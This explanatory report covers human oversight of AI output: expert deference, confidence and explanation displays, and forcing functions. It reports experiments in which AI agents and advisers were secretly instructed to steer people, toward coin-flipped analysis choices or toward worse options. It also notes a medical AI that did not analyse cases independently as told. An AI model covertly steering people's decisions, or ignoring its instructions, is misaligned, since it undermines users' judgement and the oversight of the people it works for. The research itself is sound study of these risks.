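The result depends on how steeply the catch rate falls. Fewer errors get through with the new software if officers catch more than half of its errors. People did better than that in the visual-search experiment, missing 16% of targets when one picture in ten contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. If targets were errors, the share of all pictures with a missed error would have fallen from 1.6% to 0.3%. Rarity alone may therefore not cancel the benefit of a better machine. The danger is greater where reviewers have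 several other tasks, as in the flight simulation, or have little reason to look.

### When there is no clear right answer

A payslip is either forged or genuine, and somebody could eventually find out which, but many expert decisions have no single right answer. Two competent analysts can study the same data, choose different methods and reach different conclusions without either having made a mistake, so a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will approve both.

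In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper Anthropic released in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts let an AI agent make such choices for them. The 50 participants were analysts experienced in *causal inference*, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment. Each spent about an hour working with the coding agent Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worthwhile.

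The board had not defined productivity, and the analysts had to make several other choices before they could estimate the gain. Turner (2026) sets out the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (*difference-in-differences*) | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms |
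| Whose gain to estimate | Farms that enrolled | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | All farms equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

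On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip set the agent's preference, so the high agreement can't be explained by the agent having found the better method. The analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points. Roughly speaking, the agent settled 72% of the decisions, and the analysts made the other 28% by themselves, agreeing with it half the time by chance.

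Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced them.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but a difference at least that large would appear in about one experiment in 14 even if the agent had no effect (*p* = 0.069). The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions, each of which could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's preferences on the first four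 decisions to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common recommendation.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People persuaded by a good argument normally repeat it without saying who first made it, so these results are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may appear. But a manager who reads the explanation can't tell whether the analyst weighed both options or adopted the agent's.

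### How the agent came to settle the choice

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

KIberblick compares this with *anchoring*, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. Experts are prone to anchoring too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted that the listing had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

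Expertise seems to help more when a solution can be clearly wrong. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science as they used an AI agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less but more often broke the work into parts and examined the agent's output. The pattern is tentative with only 20 people, but it is plausible because an expert can recognise an invalid solution, whereas both options on the cooperative's data would pass an expert's inspection.

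People without special expertise can also overlook bad advice when one option is clearly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel. Each problem had one best option and three worse ones, and some advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse one. On financial questions, those advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of the people they advised called them helpful. Unlike the farming agent, these advisers were set up to work against the user, so the results show how hard bad advice is to notice but don't measure how often ordinary advisers give it.

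### How far the trial's results extend

The 86% figure comes from an agent instructed to take sides, which may argue harder than an ordinary one. But ordinary agents also favour some options. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without those instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial doesn't establish how strongly people follow an agent that merely tends to choose one method.

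The study also used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Someone who had worked for the cooperative for years might have had firmer views about what productivity should mean. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting most of the data, but after the first 17 participants had started.

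The agent made the work faster and apparently better in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. This comparison is much less reliable than the coin-flip results. Only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The 55% therefore represents about six people, and the group of 11 may have differed from the other 50 in skill or familiarity with AI tools.

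If the difference is real, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get more coding mistakes. The two findings are compatible because an agent can write sound code for either measure of productivity while, in effect, deciding which measure the analyst uses. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) begins from the common assumption that the agent does the technical work and the expert makes the decisions that matter. In this trial, the experts had the authority to make those decisions but mostly didn't use it.

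### Reviewers who share the machine's errors

A reviewer can catch an error only by disagreeing with the machine. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how often the reviewer and the machine are each wrong, and on whether they are wrong about the same cases.

Suppose software gets 500 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong. Two officers are wrong equally often when they decide without seeing its output. One makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, while the other learned the job from the same past decisions as the software and tends to make the same mistakes.

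| Officer | Officer's own errors | Errors shared with the software | Software errors the officer can catch | Sound decisions the officer would challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 500 | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| Similar mistakes | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

Both officers are 95% accurate, but one can catch nearly five times as many of the software's errors as the other. That officer also challenges more of the software's correct decisions, so the bank needs a way to settle disagreements, such as phoning the applicant's employer. Agreement from the officer whose mistakes are similar to the software's is much less reassuring, because that officer would approve 400 of its errors even after careful, independent thought.

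Sharing information has the same effect as sharing training. An officer who reads only the merged credit file from the earlier example will repeat the software's mistake.

People often fail to allow for the overlap between an AI tool's evidence and their own. In an experiment with hundreds of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that access to an AI tool's predictions did not improve performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both were often based on the same image.

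Suppose a radiologist and the software both start from even odds, and the same shadow on an X-ray leads each to estimate a 70% chance of disease. If they had relied on separate evidence, the combined chance would be about 84%. Because both relied on the same shadow, it is still about 70%, and a radiologist who treats the software's estimate as confirmation becomes too confident. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI trained on information the radiologist doesn't have could help more than the most accurate one.

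The radiologists paid too little attention to the AI's predictions, while the analysts in the farming trial followed their AI agent's advice most of the time. One likely reason is that the radiologists had their own reading of the image to compare with the prediction, but many of the analysts had not yet formed a view when they received the advice.

Reviewers can also pick up the same errors and preferences from a shared model. If an analyst uses an agent to write a report and a colleague uses the same agent to review it, both may receive the same argument for the same method. Their agreement is then little more evidence for the method than the agent's original preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

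### When following the machine is reasonable

Under the expected-cost rule, an officer who is no more accurate than the software and can't obtain new information is right to follow it without checking, so doing this isn't always complacent.

It can also be reasonable to check only some of the machine's work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI's draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is high enough. The reviewer should check more drafts when errors are more harmful, and fewer when a long queue is waiting, because each extra minute on one draft delays all the others.

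This works only if reviewers can recognise risky drafts at a glance. They may notice a garbled paragraph, but they will rarely notice a confidently stated calculation based on a mistyped income. If most of the machine's remaining errors are like this, a reviewer can follow the model's policy perfectly and still skip the drafts that most need checking.

When several answers are defensible, following the machine does little harm if they all lead to the same result. For example, an analyst might reasonably accept the agent's way of weighting farms after finding that both ways give a gain of about 6%, well above the cooperative's threshold. But if one gives 5% and the other 2%, the choice determines whether farmers keep the service, so the board should at least see both figures. The choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative wants to achieve, so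 the analyst could have asked the board.

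## Does showing a machine's confidence and reasons help people judge its output?

Showing a machine's confidence helps people see which of its answers to doubt, but their decisions improve only if they can do better than the machine on those cases. Showing its reasons often persuades people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and helps mainly when the reasons make an answer much easier to check. Far less is known about the effect of showing what a machine is doing at the moment.

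| What the display shows | In the loan office | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| How sure the system is | "Refuse, 72% confident" | The officer looks harder at the less certain cases |
| Why it gave this answer | "Main reason: two missed rent payments" | The officer notices when a reason is wrong or weak |
| What it is doing now | "No reply from the credit agency since 10:40" | The officer steps in before bad decisions go out |

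### More trust or better judgement

*Appropriate reliance* means following a machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Showing a machine's confidence or reasons can make people follow it more often without making their reliance more appropriate. In a made-up example, an officer and a machine disagree about 100 applications, and the machine is right about 70.

| Display | Officer accepts right answers | Officer accepts wrong answers | Right decisions |
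|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Persuasive | 80% | 80% | 62 |
| Informative | 80% | 40% | 74 |

With the persuasive display, the officer makes 12 more right decisions but is no better at telling the software's good answers from its bad ones. An officer who copied the software every time would get 70 right without reading anything. So people who decide better with a display may only be copying more often from software that is more accurate than they are. To rule this out, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the software was wrong.

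### Confidence as a number

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer first, then chose between it and a model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

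Showing the model's confidence affected people's trust as intended. When the model was more than 80% confident, people who saw the confidence figure switched to its answer more often than people who didn't. When it was less than 60% confident, they seemed to switch less often. People who didn't see the figure switched at about the same rate however confident the model was.

Their final answers were no more accurate, though. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of its confidence. In the expected-cost rule, a confidence display gives the reviewer an estimate of *p*, the machine's chance of being wrong. Overriding the machine helps only if the reviewer's own chance of error, *h*, is lower than *p*, and in this study it was higher.

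Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures may improve decisions when the person and the model know different things, as when the loan officer can phone the newcomer's employer. In their experiment, telling some participants that the model lacked one important fact, marital status, made little difference. However, each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

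The usefulness of a confidence display also depends on how well the machine's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on this measure for factual questions, where 0.5 is chance.

### Doubt in words

People who use a chatbot usually see no confidence figure, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Wording could therefore guide people well if it matched the model's real chance of being right.

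*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations from language models did not help people judge the models' answers. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The 301 participants read the models' answers with short explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

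Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording so that an answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, they analysed only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, readers estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

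Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of subjects such as physics. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one.

People who can look things up have more to gain from seeing how confident a machine is. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on half the questions. For two of those groups, half the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but").

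| Group | Right answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 1.6 |
| AI, no doubt | 64% | 2.1 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 68% | 2.0 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 73% | 2.1 |

Doubt expressed in the first person clearly improved people's accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal doubt could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it gave no clue to which answers were wrong. It probably made people more careful in general, since they reported relying less on the AI's answer when it came with doubt. Doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more.

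The people without AI were the quickest and at least as accurate as any other group. This doesn't show that AI help is generally worse than none, because the AI in this study was wrong half the time and few organisations would use such a system. But a warning does have to offset the effect of seeing a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt in any answer, people got the question right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who never saw its answer.

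### Reasons that persuade

An explanation should let a reader reject an answer whose reasons are poor. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by having people judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, as separate tasks, and answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. The researchers chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so participants could not improve their accuracy just by copying the AI.

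Every participant who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People with AI help were right 89% of the time when they saw only the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

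The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations tended to persuade people to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. The first highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. In the second, a person instead of the AI chose which phrases to highlight. This made no significant difference, so poor machine-generated explanations were not the whole problem.

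In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models also made people rely more on the AI, mostly when its predictions were wrong, and accuracy barely changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants the AI's answer first and then its explanation. They were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the answer and 49% after reading the explanation, while their confidence rose. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying its answers than by weighing its reasons.

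### When reasons help

Whether people check an explanation depends partly on how much work that takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right.

When software errs on 1 case in 20, as in the previous section's example, an officer who spends £1 of effort checking each case needs a reward of £20 for each error caught to make checking worthwhile. If an explanation reduces the effort to 10p, £2 is enough. But if checking the explanation takes as much effort as deciding the case from scratch, the reward still has to be £20, and many people will accept the answer without checking it.

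Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce how often people accepted a wrong answer from the AI, which matches the earlier research. On harder mazes, explanations did reduce it, and those that were easier to follow reduced it more. The last experiment measured how much money an explanation was worth to people, and they valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

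An explanation helps when checking the answer with it takes much less effort than working out the answer without it. A large maze is slow to solve, but anyone can quickly follow a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its total by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much guesswork as estimating the total without it.

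For the earlier bank applicant who typed an income of £300,000 instead of £30,000, displaying the software's 99.9% confidence would discourage the officer from checking the application. But if the display also gave "income of £300,000" as the main reason, and the form listed the applicant as a teaching assistant, the officer could spot the error in seconds.

An explanation would help much less for the applicant whose credit file had been merged with a stranger's. The software might correctly report that the car in Leeds influenced its decision, but the officer sees the same file and has no reason to doubt it. The officer would still have to phone the applicant to check. An accurate explanation of the software's answer doesn't help much if the reader has nothing to compare it with.

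Pointing people to the evidence may be more useful than giving them an argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people may have gone to the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

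*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result more favourable to explanations. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (margin of error 0% to 33%), or 2 to 4 percentage points, so the benefit is small and may be close to nothing. They did not make people measurably worse at overriding wrong advice, but breaking the AI's advice into finer parts did.

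### What the machine is doing now

A person on the loop has to know when to step in, but neither a confidence score nor a list of reasons shows that the software has stopped receiving data or started working on the wrong task. A status display should help people notice faults sooner. The EDPS says interfaces should alert operators promptly and make the system's state clear, because people without accurate and timely information may not detect an error in time to correct it.

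The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as one example of people and automation working badly together. The aircraft's MCAS software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS says pilots struggled to override it because of limited transparency and inadequate training, and that this contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Because the crashes had several causes, they can't show how much a better display would have helped, and the EDPS cites no experiment comparing status displays.

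There are still good reasons to want a status report. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, which implies that operators should see how hard the controls are working as well as whether the plant is running normally. The source of the report also matters. A supervisor who read only the reports of the AI agent that had messaged the wrong person would have seen nothing wrong. A separate log of each message's recipient could have revealed the mistake at the first turn.

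### The average over many experiments

The results of a single experiment may be due to an unusual task or a poor design. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

They measured differences in standard deviations to put results from different tasks on one scale. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An organisation that cared only about the measured performance would, on average, have done better using the stronger of the two alone.

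The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
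| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the machine. This fits the experiments on confidence, in which people recognised doubtful answers but couldn't improve on them.

Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to the pooled results, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. This advice is reasonable for explanations in general, but some kinds may still work. The average combines explanations that make the output easier to check with others that don't, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

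Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

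This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations may have improved, but merely persuasive ones would also produce this result. In these experiments, the AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were, so anything that made them follow it more often would tend to raise their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching link when the comparison was with the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. They treat the association with larger gains as a hypothesis for controlled experiments, since studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

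### The EDPS's doubts, and a reply

The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that explanations improve oversight. It argues that explanations mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when a case is beyond the system's abilities, which is when a person is most needed. A coherent explanation can even make a flawed system look sound. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

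The same document later recommends explanations, citing the maze experiments to show that people benefit from simple ones. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can be easy to read without making the answer easy to check. A clinician can read a one-line reason for a drug in seconds but still has to work out whether the drug suits the patient. In a maze, a simple explanation makes a wrong turn easy to see. The EDPS's evidence therefore counts against explanations that only sound clear, but it does not rule out explanations that let a reader test the answer.

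Explanations can also help people examine a whole system instead of a single decision. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations showed that an image classifier was using snow to recognise huskies. A developer who finds such a flaw can correct it for every later image, so even a slow and difficult explanation may be worth reading once. The same kind of explanation is much less useful to a loan officer who has only a few minutes for each file.

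These replies only partly address the point about unfamiliar cases. An officer reading an explanation can spot the £300,000 income as an error because they know roughly what a teaching assistant earns. When a case is new to both the reviewer and the machine, a clear list of reasons may reassure careful and careless reviewers alike.

### Error costs and human time

Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of higher stakes in their fourth maze experiment, where they varied how much 114 people earned for a correct answer. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when correct answers earned them more. This supports the idea that reviewers check more when they have more to gain, but an error that harms someone else may not affect what the reviewer earns. A loan officer, for example, may lose nothing personally when the bank wrongly refuses an applicant. The income experiment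 can't show whether a confidence display matters more when mistakes do more harm, because participants always gained 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

There is also little evidence that transparency saves time. In the medical experiment, people spent longer on a question when the answer began with impersonal doubt, about 2.2 minutes compared with 1.8, though the extra time may have been well spent. In the 2026 experiment, the most persuasive explanations slowed people down without improving accuracy. Other designs could hardly have detected a saving, because Zhang and colleagues made everyone wait ten seconds before answering, and *AutoAnalysis* combines speed and accuracy in a single average.

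A bank could measure the time a display saves by comparing the hours its officers need to catch the same number of errors with and without it. In the earlier example of 2,000 doubtful applications a month, an explanation that pointed to the decisive line of a bank statement might cut each review from twelve minutes to nine, saving 100 hours a month. An explanation that took a minute to read but left all the checking to the officer would add about 33 hours.

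## Which ways of arranging the review keep human judgement active?

People copy fewer of a machine's mistakes when they have to answer before seeing its advice, but they may also ignore more of its good advice. An organisation can also give experts a shorter list of answers, plant errors to test reviewers, limit how long people work or make mistakes easier to undo. Researchers have tested answering first much more than breaks, rotation and most proposals for supervising AI agents.

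### Forcing functions

A busy reviewer can ignore an explanation on a screen. A *forcing function* is a step that makes the reviewer think before accepting a machine's output. Medicine used similar steps before AI, including checklists and "time-outs" in which doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. The first design asked for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, then allowed changes. The second made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked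 a button. The study compared these designs with simple displays, which showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

| | No AI | Simple display | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people with a simple display, but still much less often than people with no AI. Their accuracy over all the questions was almost the same as with the simple display. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

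A bank could use these figures to estimate when a forcing function is worthwhile. Suppose its software gets 100 of 2,000 applications wrong. At the same rates, a forcing function would prevent 19 mistakes among those 100 and add about 95 among the other 1,900. It would be worthwhile only if accepting one of the software's mistakes did more than five times as much harm as overruling one of its right answers. If the software got 500 wrong, the forcing function would prevent 95 mistakes and add 75, so it would be worthwhile even if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. A forcing function is therefore most useful for cases the software is most likely to get wrong, or where accepting its mistakes would be especially harmful.

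The three designs did about equally well, so the choice depends mainly on how much time each one adds. A 30-second delay on 2,000 applications a month adds about 17 hours of waiting. A button adds almost no time, but an officer in a hurry can click it straight away.

Users found the forcing functions more complex than the simple displays, and they tended to do best on the AI's wrong answers when they trusted and liked the system least. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions helped both groups find the right ingredient, but only those who enjoyed effortful thinking clearly got better at also choosing the best replacement. That group trusted and liked the forcing functions less than the simple displays, while the other group showed no clear preference. A bank that chose its procedures by staff survey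 might therefore drop a forcing function because the officers it helped most complained about it.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Later experiments have mostly tested the design in which people answer first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly divided 240 student teachers at a Chinese university into three groups. They read about classroom problems and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's preferred answer, and half contained a plausible mistake.

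When the advice was misleading, students who answered before seeing it were right 54% of the time, about as often as the group with no AI, compared with 37% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, students who answered first were right 65% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy from answering first. Misleading advice is likely to be less common in ordinary use, so the overall benefit of answering first would probably be smaller.

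Answering first probably helped because the students had a view of their own to compare with the advice. But people can become attached to that view. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their answers and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so seeing its answers first slightly improved their results, even though they copied some of its mistakes. The order made little difference to life-threatening findings.

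Answering first did not slow the radiologists, but it may have slightly slowed the doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using ordinary reference materials, who scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's opinion first gave a clear advantage of about 9%. Cases took an average of 10.5 minutes when the AI went first and 11.5 minutes when the doctor did, a difference that could also be due to chance.

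The AI in this trial could see the doctors' answers when it gave its second opinion. Its developers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A bank that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the software record its answer before it receives the officer's.

These trials suggest that answering first is most useful when copying the machine's mistakes would have serious consequences and the reviewer either is about as accurate as the machine or has information it lacks. If the machine is clearly more accurate, the reviewer's attachment to a first answer can do more harm than good.

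Forcing functions don't always work, even against bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and the rest answered no questions.

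People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered changes, but no group did significantly better than people who answered no questions. After adjusting for individual differences, the researchers found that looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. The questions appeared after participants had rated the AI's plan and draft, so they had less opportunity to form an independent view. People who considered changes found their questions more helpful than those who looked for assumptions did, although they accepted more flawed drafts.

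### Giving experts a short list

When a decision has many possible answers, a machine can narrow them to a list, called a prediction set, and leave the person to choose from it. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez tested such lists in a large experiment on labelling images, described in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). Unless the images were very easy, people were more accurate with shorter lists. They also did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could ignore it.

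People can do better with less freedom. In this made-up example, an officer has to identify the cause of each of 1,000 disputed card payments. For each payment, the software lists some of the ten possible causes, and the list contains the right one 95% of the time.

| Officer's first choice | Cases | Result when the officer must use the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and on the list | 770 | 770 right |
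| Right, but not on the list | 30 | None right |
| Wrong, and the list rules it out but contains the right cause | 120 | Officer chooses again and gets 90 right |
| Wrong, all other cases | 80 | None right |

The officer would get 800 cases right alone and 860 with the compulsory lists. Letting the officer go outside the list could correct the errors in the 30 cases where the list omits a right answer. But the officer can't tell which cases those are, and would probably also keep some wrong answers that the list rules out.

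The method does harm in those 30 cases, because the officer would have got them right without help. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep the rate of such cases below a limit that the designer chooses. Using people's decisions from two earlier studies, they found that reducing this harm also reduced overall accuracy.

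The length of a list can also show how certain the machine is, with a longer list signalling less certainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial that compared lists whose length varied in this way with fixed-length lists designed to contain the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the lists that varied. It is less clear whether a list works better than other ways of showing uncertainty, such as one answer with a confidence figure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that researchers still lack a clear account of this, and that the best way for a person to use a list is poorly defined.

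A compulsory list is risky when missing one of the possible answers would be disastrous. In the tests by Singh and colleagues described earlier, when the rarer outcome was the right answer, the standard method's sets left it out most of the time. A hospital that made such lists compulsory could prevent a doctor from diagnosing a rare and deadly disease. It could keep every dangerous disease on every list, but the lists would be longer and less helpful.

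### Planting errors

Real bombs are so rare in airport baggage that screeners almost never find out how good they are at detecting them. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener catches it and gives feedback. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

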